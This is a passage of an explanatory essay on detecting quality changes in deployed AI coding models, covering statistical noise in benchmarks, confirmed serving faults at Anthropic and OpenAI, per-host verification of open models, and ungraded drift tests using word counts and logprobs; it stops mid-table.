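It is sensible for planning, and perhaps cautious, to assume that 20% of outcomes differ from one run to the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench-Verified, an easier relative of SWE-Bench-Pro. They used three models, each in two harnesses. The score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 points depending on which single run they picked, and the standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, that is about what we would see if slightly over a fifth of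 outcomes differed between runs. The agents in *All the Noises* seem steadier, which is why 20% may be cautious.

Pairing could have changed the conclusion about the January alarm. If the baseline also came from 655 runs on the same tasks, and 20% of the paired outcomes differed, the margin would be 3.4 points and a four-point drop would be significant. It would stay significant as long as fewer than about 27% of outcomes differed. So crazygringo was right that the uncertainty was missing, but the usual correction for it may have been too severe. A table of results for each task on each day would show whether the drop was significant, and any tracker can publish one at no extra cost.

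This precision applies only to the tasks in the set. With 50 tasks, a four-point drop could come from two that used to pass every time and now fail every time. Claude Code may have become worse at a whole class of problems, or a website from which those two tasks download a component may have gone offline. Running the same set thousands of times will confirm that the two tasks now fail, but finding out whether the weakness is general requires more tasks.

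Some tasks may also be broken, which can make a drop look smaller than it is. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench-Pro tasks are broken. MarginLab's selection may contain fewer. But if 30% of the tasks in a set always fail, a ten-point drop on the working tasks will appear as a seven-point drop overall.

### Eighteen false alarms a year

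At the 5% level, an unchanged model will trigger a false alarm on one test in twenty. This is tolerable for a single test planned in advance, but a tracker that tests every day will raise about 18 false alarms a year. About nine of these will look like declines and the rest like improvements. The chance of a 30-day month with no false alarm in either direction is about 21%.

A real drop may not stand out from this background. Even with an exact baseline, a true fall from 58% to 48% would trigger MarginLab's daily alarm on only about three days in ten. A user who checks the tracker whenever the model frustrates them will eventually see an alarm that seems to confirm their suspicion, whether or not the model has got worse.

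A tracker's chart can make chance variation easier to mistake for a real drop. Brown's *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* plots daily pass rates like share prices, with a bar running from the previous day's rate to the current day's and a thin line marking a 90% confidence interval. Even if a model hasn't changed, its pass rate will fall outside a 90% interval on about 36 days a year. Each bar compares two noisy daily rates, so most of the movement is probably chance.

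The crudest remedy is a stricter threshold. To limit false alarms to one in twenty years, a daily test would need a significance level of 5% divided by 365. The margin on 50 runs would then rise from 14 points to about 27, and the tracker would miss nearly every change of interest.

A better method adds up small shortfalls over time. AI Stupid Level's *Claude Opus 5* page describes a Page–Hinkley test, which keeps a running total of how far each day's score falls below the average so far. Scattered bad days mostly cancel against good ones, while a lasting decline pushes the total up until it crosses a limit. The limit is 0.30 for the tracker's coding and reasoning tests. For its noisier tool-use tests, the total must stay above 0.50 for three daily runs in a row. The method suits a modest, persistent decline, but the three-day rule would have made it nearly useless for a fault that Anthropic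 fixed on the third day.

When the daily 50-task run looks bad, testers could also immediately run 1,500 fresh attempts and judge the model on those alone. At $2 to $3 each, this would cost $3,000 to $4,500, much less than running 1,500 attempts every day. But they would have to start before the provider changed anything else.

### Noise that more runs leave in place

The coin-toss formulas apply only if the runs are independent. But all the runs on a given day may be affected by the same slow server, full disk or new version of the harness. Adding more runs that day does not remove an error they have in common.

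If shared conditions move the pass rate from day to day with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the standard error of one day's result becomes

$$SE_{\text{day}} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \tau^2}$$

If $\tau$ is two points, 3,000 runs in a single day have a margin of 4.3 points, compared with 1.8 if the runs were independent. Spreading the same runs over 30 days reduces the margin to 1.9 points, because the good and bad days average out. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add more days before adding more runs per day.

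Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) provides the best measurements of these shared conditions. A coding agent works inside a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's engineers had noticed that their scores on a test called Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official ones, and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors. They ran the test under six allowances, keeping the model, the harness and the tasks the same. The score was six points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones.

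Crashes explain only part of this. When the engineers raised the limits to three times the recommended allowance, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that no longer crashed would have failed anyway. When they raised the limits further, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost four, because the extra memory let the agent use solutions that had been impossible before. On one statistical task, some models first installed a large set of standard software, and under the strict limits they ran out of memory before writing any code. Other models wrote the mathematics from scratch, which needed much less memory.

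A tester who moves to a cheaper server could therefore record a drop in a model that has not changed. The size of the risk depends on the tasks. When Anthropic gave agents five times as much memory on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, the score rose by only 1.54 points. MarginLab's tasks are more like these problems than Terminal-Bench's, so memory alone probably didn't cause the January drop, though it could account for a good part of a drop that size.

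Time limits work in a similar way. If the provider's servers reply more slowly, an agent with an hour for a task will get through fewer steps. Anthropic's engineers had seen pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the servers respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but they had not measured the effect. They recommended running tests at several times on several days, and being sceptical of differences below three points unless the testers have documented and matched their set-ups.

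Whether server load counts as noise depends on what the tracker is meant to measure. Press listed overloaded servers among the random things that can disturb a score. Another commenter replied that a tracker ought to measure exactly this, since a customer who gets worse answers at busy times is getting a worse service. I agree with the commenter if the worse answers come without warning. But when a refusal says the service is overloaded, a person would try again later, so a tracker should count such refusals separately from wrong answers.

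The model's arithmetic also adds some randomness. Computers round off numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other people's requests the server is handling at the time. Usually this makes no difference, but when two possible next words are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. This is one reason a temperature of 0, which tells the model always to take the likeliest word, doesn't guarantee identical answers. Bjarnason and colleagues still found standard deviations above 1.5 points at that setting.

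Rounding differences of this kind should help about as often as they hurt, so they aren't evidence that models get worse under heavy load, as several people on Hacker News thought. They scatter the scores without lowering the average, so extra runs reduce their effect, but not the effect of a smaller memory allowance.

Harness versions are the most awkward case for MarginLab because it tests the finished product, so it can't separate the effect of a Claude Code update from that of a change in the model. Recording the version number with every run would at least show whether a drop coincided with an update.

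One suggestion in the frontpage thread is to run an open model, whose weights anybody can download and keep, on the same tasks alongside Claude Code. If both scores fall on the same day, the likely cause is the testing equipment or the tasks. If only Claude Code's score falls, the tester can rule out most of the shared equipment as the cause, but not a slowdown on Anthropic's servers. The open model's scores also vary from run to run, so if the two models' results are equally noisy, the tester needs about twice as many runs of each to detect the same change.

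### The moving scores of GPT-6 Astra

Companies face the same problems when they measure their own models. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement and found that the company had revised the launch scores within hours. By the next evening, OpenAI had reversed some of the changes.

| Score | First copy, September 3 | Later that day | September 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
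| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, so a lower rate is better. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run.

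This is quite believable for the mathematics scores. All the FrontierMath figures, including Astra's unchanged 97.6%, are consistent with a test of 41 problems. If so, Fable fell nearly ten points because it solved 32 problems instead of 36, and it returned to 83% by solving two more. At that pass rate, the margin of error on 41 problems is more than 11 points.

Other differences came from changes in test conditions rather than chance, so extra runs would not remove them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on OpenAI's version of a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and OpenAI later said that the higher score came from a level of reasoning effort that customers could not buy. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI 3 required an especially powerful harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and that the test's creators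 would publish both results side by side from then on.

Leaving out tasks can also shift a score. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would have been 67%. Someone who later ran all 500 would see a three-point drop even though the model had not changed.

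OpenAI also noted in its announcement that its scores were "the maximum at any effort". The highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If five settings are equally good and each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of the five will on average be about 1.7 points above the true score. A user who measures the same model once, at one setting, should expect a lower score even if OpenAI has changed nothing.

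Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the change in the hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% was noise. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the technical document published with Astra did not give the number of test items. With 100 items, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of error of about four points, so the change could easily be noise. With 5,000 items, the margin is about half a point, and a change that large would need an explanation other than noise.

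## Did fixed prompt sets catch the drops that really happened?

Fixed prompt sets mostly did not catch the drops. Since August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed several faults in their products, and in most cases users complained before any fixed prompt set showed a drop. The prompt sets worked much better once engineers suspected a particular cause and could test for it directly.

Confirmed faults are the best check we have on these tests, because we know that something really was wrong and roughly when.

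| Fault | Dates | Reach | What the evaluations showed | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude: misrouted requests | Aug 5 – Sept 4, 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | Nothing clear | Users |
| Claude: corrupted output | Aug 25 – Sept 2, 2025 | Not published | Nothing clear | Users |
| Claude: faulty token selection | Late Aug – Sept 12, 2025 | Not published | Nothing clear | Anthropic for Haiku 3.5, users for Opus 3 |
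| Codex: older machines | Withdrawn Oct 2025 | Not published | Slightly lower scores, once OpenAI tested each hardware type | OpenAI, after general complaints |
| Claude Code: lower default effort | March 4 – April 7, 2026 | Everyone who kept the default | Slightly lower scores, which Anthropic accepted | Users |
| Claude Code: erased reasoning | March 26 – April 10, 2026 | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | Nothing | Users |
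| Claude Code: length limit | April 16 – 20, 2026 | Everyone on three models | Nothing at first, then a 3% drop on a broader set | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| Codex: less reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Not published | No published result | Users |

The table is a biased sample. If a change fails a company's tests before release, the company doesn't ship it, so the table leaves out what may be the prompt sets' most common successes. It also leaves out any fault that nobody noticed. "Users" in the last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because some users complain after almost every release, whether or not anything is wrong.

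### Three faults at once

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, traced a month of complaints about Claude to three faults in the serving layer.

From August 5, Anthropic mistakenly sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

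On August 25 a misconfiguration began giving high probabilities to tokens that should almost never appear. A few people who asked a question in English got an answer with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2.

The last fault was harder to pin down. Before a model picks its next token, the software finds the most likely candidates, and Anthropic used a fast, approximate method to do this. In December 2024 its engineers had added a workaround for a related problem. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a bug in the compiler, the program that translates their code into instructions for the chip. The fast method now sometimes returned completely wrong candidates and dropped the most likely token. This happened only with certain batch sizes (the number of requests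 a chip handles together) and certain model configurations. The bug could also appear or vanish depending on which operations had run before it or whether debugging tools were on.

A prompt that failed because of this bug might well pass a minute later, as it might if the failure were due to ordinary randomness. A tester who reran the failures would probably have dismissed them.

Anthropic began receiving complaints in early August but could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches a passing answer. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them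 with the traffic change made that day. In its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

### How a fault disappears into an average

Suppose a fault affects a share $f$ of requests and lowers the pass rate on those requests by $L$ points. A test that sends single prompts to the whole service will then see a drop of

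$$\Delta = f \times L$$

With $f$ at 0.8%, the score can fall by at most 0.8 points, and it falls that far only if the model would otherwise have passed every prompt and the fault ruined every answer it touched. Smaller losses soon become undetectable. The table uses a starting pass rate of 58% and the last section's formula for catching a drop four times in five.

| Share of requests affected | Loss on those requests | Drop in the overall score | Runs needed on each side |
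|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10 points | 0.08 points | about 6 million |
| 16% | 10 points | 1.6 points | about 15,000 |
| 16% | 30 points | 4.8 points | about 1,700 |
| 100% | 10 points | 10 points | about 390 |

At 50 runs a day, 15,000 runs take 300 days. The misrouting stood at 16% for an hour.

Users could still notice the fault because it did not affect them all equally. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, its follow-ups usually went there too. A developer in that position was close to the bottom row of the table, while a colleague saw nothing unusual. That is why the reports seemed to contradict one another, and why a flat line on a public tracker doesn't refute an individual's complaint.

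Dilution affects tests of coding agents less, because each task involves many requests. If a task takes 50 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of getting a bad reply, about a third of tasks will contain at least one. If one in ten of those tasks failed as a result, the pass rate would fall by about three points, compared with less than a tenth of a point if each task took a single request. The real drop was probably smaller, because sticky routing concentrates bad replies in fewer tasks and Claude can often recover from one.

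The obvious remedy is to run the prompts separately on each group of servers, so that $f$ is 100% for the faulty group. Only the provider can do this, because outsiders can't choose their server. Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, which should help if it breaks the results down by server. A single average over all production traffic would dilute the drop as much as before.

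A narrower grading rule can also help. A model that is working properly almost never puts Thai characters in an answer to an English question, so a few cases are enough to raise an alarm. If a fault does this to one answer in a thousand, 3,000 runs have a 95% chance of producing at least one example, but the pass rate would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic has since added a check for unexpected characters to its release process. The check will catch that fault if it returns, but it would not have caught the misrouting.

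### Claude Code in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced the next wave of complaints to three changes across Claude Code and two related products. The API was unaffected, so bare prompts sent to it could not have shown any of the three.

On March 4 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. The company's evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort and much less waiting on most tasks. So the tests detected this drop before release, and Anthropic accepted the drop for the gain in speed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concluded that internal tests had failed to catch any of the three changes, which is a little unfair in this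 case.

Anthropic also announced the change in a dialog box. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users. One developer replied that he had not known about the change until output quality "nosedived", and that he had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7 and called the decision the wrong tradeoff.

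Both descriptions may be accurate. If a tenth of the tasks in a test need long thought, and the pass rate on those falls by 30 points, the average falls by only three. A developer who uses the model mainly for hard tasks will see a drop much closer to 30 points. This is dilution again, this time across tasks, and publishing separate scores for easy and hard tasks would have exposed it.

The prompt sets' clearest success was detecting the drop caused by the length limit. On April 16, alongside the release of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations on each version. One evaluation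 showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

Engineers have a large advantage over outsiders, who have to compare this week's results with last month's. Engineers can test both versions of the prompt on the same tasks in the same week, so they need no old baseline, and a slow server or a broken task affects both versions equally. But Anthropic did not publish the number of runs or say how many evaluations it tried. If it tried twenty evaluations, one would probably show a "significant" change by chance. The result is more convincing because it appeared in both models.

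### Sessions that no test prompt reaches

More runs would not have helped to catch the fault that Anthropic introduced on March 26. During a Claude Code session, Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of the conversation to avoid reprocessing it all at each turn. They discard the copy after a long enough pause, so the next message costs more to process. Anthropic therefore decided that when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code would clear the model's older reasoning once and then carry on as normal.

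The bug cleared Claude's older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug lasted until April 10.

A typical test sends a prompt, grades the answer and closes the session. No session sits idle for an hour, so $f$ is zero and the measured drop is zero, however large the loss and however often the test runs. But for some users the share was high. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 sessions he had left open and estimated that he spent more time in such "stale" sessions than in new ones.

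A test for this fault would start a task, wait 61 minutes, and ask a question whose answer depends on the earlier reasoning. The test is easy to run, but somebody has to think of it first, and users might do many other things in the middle of a session. Even that test might have passed on Anthropic's own machines, because an unrelated internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce, and a change in how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The faulty code had also got past human and automated review, and finding the cause took more than a week.

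Codex had a similar problem. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (Fitch, 2026) traced a fault that OpenAI had shipped on October 1, 2025, in version 0.43.0 of the Codex program. Programs that Codex started did not receive the same environment variables (settings inherited from the user's system) as programs the user started directly. Some of them fell back to other behaviour without an error message, and Codex could feel slow for no visible reason. According to Fitch, this happened only in release builds on machines with certain arrangements of those settings.

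Later that month, as Tibo described, OpenAI ran evaluations on every version of the program from 0.40 onwards, including the faulty one, but the team did not find this fault. The team's test machines may not have had the arrangement that triggered it. Fitch reported the cause, with benchmarks, on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

### The public trackers in the same weeks

MarginLab built its daily tracker in response to Anthropic's 2025 faults, according to Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. The tracker runs Claude Code itself, so changes to the default effort and the system prompt could have affected its results. In early April 2026, while programmers on Hacker News were arguing about how much worse Claude Code had become, the tracker's status was "nominal".

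The lower default had been live for about a month, long enough for some 1,700 runs. With a baseline of similar size, a test with that many runs will usually catch a fall of about five points but may well miss a smaller one. So "nominal" is decent evidence against a collapse on MarginLab's tasks, but it is compatible with the slight loss that Anthropic had measured and has no bearing on sessions left idle for an hour.

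The length limit was live for four days, or about 200 runs. Even with a perfectly known baseline, the margin of error on 200 runs is more than six points, so a 3% drop had little chance of being detected.

The length limit was also hard to detect because it arrived on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7. Brown, who sells access to several companies' models, reported a typical pass rate of about 54% in the first two weeks of Opus 4.6 and about 65% in the first two weeks of Opus 4.7. The baseline for Opus 4.7 therefore includes the four days with the limit, and nobody outside Anthropic had an earlier score without it. The pass rate rose by 11 points even though an instruction in the system prompt was lowering it for part of that time. A user who complained that week would have had good reason to, but the chart would have seemed to prove them wrong.

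### What 6,852 session files could show

The most detailed complaint of that spring was based on saved work sessions, not a fixed prompt set. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a report on Claude Code's public issue page on April 2, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* (2026). The report analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which the model makes to read files, edit them or run commands. Longport (2026) describes the files as her team's. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) provides a full text with the same figures and a note that Claude wrote it.

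The audit's most useful measure is the number of files the model read per edit, since a careful programmer looks at the surrounding code before changing anything. This ratio averaged 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 and 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. The share of edits made to files the model had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%.

| Week beginning | Reads per edit | What Anthropic changed that week |
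|---|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 | |
| February 2 | 6.3 | |
| February 9 | 5.2 | Model decides how long to think, by default |
| February 16 | 2.8 | |
| February 23 | 3.2 | |
| March 2 | 2.5 | Lower default effort |
| March 9 | 2.2 | |
| March 16 | 1.7 | |
| March 23 | 2.0 | Bug that erased reasoning |
| March 30 | 1.6 | |

Most of the fall came before the first fault that Anthropic later confirmed. The lower default effort could account for some of the slide from 2.5 to 1.6, but it can't explain the drop in February. The dates fit badly with InfoQ's statement that the symptoms in the audit aligned closely with Anthropic's three causes. The data end on April 1, two weeks before the length limit existed, and overlap with the bug that erased reasoning only in their last few days.

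The audit blamed a reduction in the model's thinking and linked it to a change in early March that hid the thinking from users. bcherny replied that this change affected only the display. He said the depth of reasoning would have been affected by a different change, the new default of February 9, which let Opus 4.6 decide how long to think. He also warned that an analysis of saved files could mistake hidden thinking for missing thinking. That is a fair objection to parts of the audit, but it doesn't apply to the ratio of reads to edits, which is based only on counts of the model's actions.

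A more serious problem is that the work changed. According to benvanik, it involved one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects by March. The baseline is also small. Its 72 unread edits were 6.2% of the total, which implies about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 in the later period. A script that catches the model trying to stop early fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but this may mean very little. The audit describes the script as a response to the new behaviour, so it may not have existed in February.

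Other details suggest that nobody checked Claude's text closely. For example, it gives 5 p.m. as the hour with the least thinking, although its table has a lower figure for 7 p.m.

The audit is good evidence that Claude Code behaved differently on this team's work from mid-February, but much weaker evidence about the cause. It covered long sessions that involved many files and followed thousands of words of house rules, which no public prompt set covers. But it lacked a fixed task. The team could have added one by saving the state of its code before a few real jobs in February and giving Claude the same jobs again in March.

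### The missing reasoning in GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's Codex complained that GPT-5.6 Sol was using up their allowances too quickly and, in some cases, that it was thinking less. On July 12 Tibo announced changes that would make the model "more efficient across the board" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Latent Space's *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) summarised a fuller explanation that followed. OpenAI had reversed some experimental changes to reasoning effort, controlled by a hidden setting known as "juice". It had also reduced the amount of text the model could hold in a session, made the model cheaper to run, and curbed its tendency to start too many helper agents.

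Users had been circulating a much more precise claim, that the juice value had been cut from 960 to 128. OpenAI confirmed that it had experimented with reasoning effort and then undone some of the changes, but the summary of its explanation contains no values, dates or share of users. If the two numbers came from asking the model about its own settings, they deserve some suspicion, because a model can misreport them.

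Even a real cut of that size might have moved a test score only slightly. Dubach found in *Finding the Performance–Cost–Speed Sweet Spot With LLMs* that Sol scored about four points higher at Max, its top effort level, than at High, for more than twice the cost. If a pass rate fell from 58% to 54%, a tester would need about 2,400 runs before the drop and as many after it to have a good chance of detecting it. At 50 runs a day, the baseline alone would take 48 days, and Sol had been generally available since July 9. A tester using the API would normally have set the effort by hand and so missed the experiment.

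Users did not need graded answers to find the changes they documented best that month. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how they noticed that the limit on session length had fallen from 353,400 usable tokens to 258,400. The number appeared in the list of models that Codex uses. A set of short prompts would have missed the change, because it affected only sessions longer than the new limit. Codex now had to summarise those sessions earlier, and the Codex team's tests in 2025 had shown that repeated summaries make results worse.

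Another user's daily speed records show that the average request took 17.95 seconds on July 12 and 59.26 seconds on July 19. The user titled the report with the claim that Codex performance had "dropped 3X", which many readers would take to mean quality. A grader that looks only at the answer would miss this slowdown. The comparison also comes from one person's changing workload, so longer requests may explain some of the increase. Running the same prompts each day would have settled that, and recording the times takes little extra work.

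### Testing each host separately

Prompt sets work much better when testers can choose which machines to compare. In October 2025, OpenAI tested each type of Codex hardware separately and found that its older machines performed slightly worse. This kept the other machines' results from diluting the difference. Tibo reported some support for the finding from another analysis, which looked for links between the hardware that served people's requests and whether they kept using Codex.

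Anyone can run this kind of test on open models. Many companies can download and serve the same weights, so a tester can send the same prompts to all of them on the same day. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for its Kimi K2 models after users complained that tool calls were unreliable. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* (2025) sends 4,000 requests to each host. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's official service, and whether the calls have the required form, which a program can verify.

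The measure of agreement is called F1. Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that the official service also made, recall is the share of the official service's calls that the host also made, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are some of the results for one version of the model in November 2025.

| Host | Requests on which it called a tool | Agreement with the official service (F1) | Calls in the required form |
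|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | (reference) | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80% or more | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | 80% or more | 72.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

A user who moved from DeepInfra to Together would nominally have kept the same model, but more than a quarter of its tool calls would have been malformed. With 1,266 calls, the margin of error on Together's figure is about 2.5 points, so chance can't explain a 28-point gap. Moonshot also ran its official service repeatedly to measure how closely the results matched from run to run. Agreement averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so the company treated anything above 80% as acceptable. Kaplan rarely found this kind of null test in studies of change over time.

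The verifier does not show that the low-scoring hosts were running a weaker model. Moonshot AI itself suggests other causes, such as outdated software or the lack of a feature that forces the output into the required form. Earlier versions of the test also favoured Moonshot's own service. They contained badly formatted labels which that service had produced and which it repaired automatically before the model saw them. Other hosts did not necessarily do the same. Moonshot has since corrected the labels, but it still sells the model and grades its competitors against its own service.

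Engineers have still used the results to find repairs, which makes them more useful than a score that only confirms a suspicion. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes using the verifier to debug Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving open models. It recommends versions of the model with newer chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the text the model reads.

Moonshot AI's later version, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, also addresses coverage, with six tests chosen because each can expose particular serving faults. A first check confirms that the host enforces the right settings, since wrong settings had caused a significant share of the odd scores that users reported. A set of competition mathematics problems forces the model to write very long answers, which can reveal memory faults and the effects of storing the weights less precisely, both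 of which short tests hide. The evaluation takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

Outsiders could use the same approach on Claude, which is available from Anthropic, Amazon and Google. In August 2025 the misrouting affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service at its worst, but only 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's. The corrupted output did not reach Amazon's or Google's service. A tester who had sent the same English prompts to Anthropic and Google at the time, and found Thai characters only in Anthropic's answers, would have known to look for the fault in Anthropic's service.

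## Can a change be detected without grading the answers?

A change can be detected without grading the answers, often for a few dollars a year. A tester who finds Thai characters in one company's English answers and none in another's has detected a difference without deciding whether any answer is right. Since 2025, several research groups have developed general tests based on this idea. These tests can detect changes much too small to affect a pass rate, but they can't show whether the model got worse.

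### Same model or different model?

An ungraded test treats a model's answers to a prompt as random draws from a distribution. If $P$ is the distribution when the tester took the baseline and $Q$ is the distribution now, the test has to choose between

$$H_0: P = Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1: P \neq Q$$

The tester samples answers, measures how far they differ from the baseline answers, and works out how often an unchanged model would produce a difference that large. If that would happen less than, say, 5% of the time, the tester concludes that something has changed.

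Detecting a change without grading takes far fewer tokens than a graded test, partly because grading discards much of the information in an answer. One of MarginLab's coding tasks costs $2 to $3 and yields a single pass or fail. An ungraded test can use an answer's length, its wording or the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. The prompts also don't have to resemble real tasks. Further training usually alters nearly all of a model's weights, so even its response to the letter "x" will probably shift a little.

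Cost matters because monitoring has to continue indefinitely. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and graded their answers. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Counting words

The simplest method needs nothing but text. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, asked five older OpenAI models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features of each text, such as its word count and how positive it sounded, and compared the results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For word count, the test plots the share of texts with at most $x$ words for each sample and finds the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

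$$D = \max_x \left| F_1(x) - F_2(x) \right|$$

When they compared two halves of the same model's texts, the test correctly found no difference for any of the five models. To limit false alarms from testing a dozen features, they also tried a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

They then mixed in texts from a newer model to imitate an update that arrives while the tester is still collecting. With 11,000 texts in each sample, comparing word counts detected the change 97% of the time when 3% of the texts were replaced, but never when 2% were. The limit is again due to dilution. At that sample size, $D$ has to reach about 1.8 percentage points, and replacing 3% of the texts can move the curve by at most three. Word count worked so well because the newer model's texts were more than two and a half times as long. A new model that wrote texts of the same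 length would have been much harder to detect this way.

The method also uses a lot of tokens compared with later methods. At the newer model's usual length, 11,000 texts come to about three million tokens.

Detecting a change gives little information about its direction. In one experiment, telling a Llama model to ignore the statement that it was "the darkest and saddest LLM ever" lowered the average sentiment of its book reviews from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1. Telling it to ignore the statement that it was the brightest and happiest also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test detected both changes easily.

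### The probabilities behind one token

Some APIs will return the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest next tokens, known as logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues found that they could monitor a model with these numbers alone:

1. Send the prompt "x", ask for one token of output, and save the logprobs of the top candidates (between 5 and 20, depending on the provider).
2. Repeat this, because the logprobs wobble slightly from one request to the next even if the model hasn't changed.
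3. Average each candidate's logprob over the earlier requests ($\bar{a}_i$) and over the later ones ($\bar{b}_i$).
4. Take the average gap over all $m$ candidates:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

5. Shuffle the earlier and later requests together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate $S$. After many shuffles, the share that give a gap at least as large as the real one is the p-value.

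One study compared detection methods on 290 altered copies of five small open models, some barely different from the original. Each method was scored by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Logprobs scored 0.915, and a graded set of 100 algebra questions scored 0.878. The graded set was nearly as accurate overall, but running it every hour would cost $332 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $0.14 for an hourly logprob request. Logprobs were also much better at detecting the smallest changes. They reliably revealed the removal of about a thousandth of a model's weights, while the algebra questions did so only when a sixteenth were removed.

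The drawback is that only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs, returned the logprobs this method needs. Providers can also unintentionally make each check more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter.

### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months, each time comparing the latest 24 samples with the 24 before. Testing at the 5% level could have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms over the about 375,000 endpoint-hours they recorded. They used a much stricter threshold, flagging a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

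They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Changes per endpoint per year | Combined tracking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
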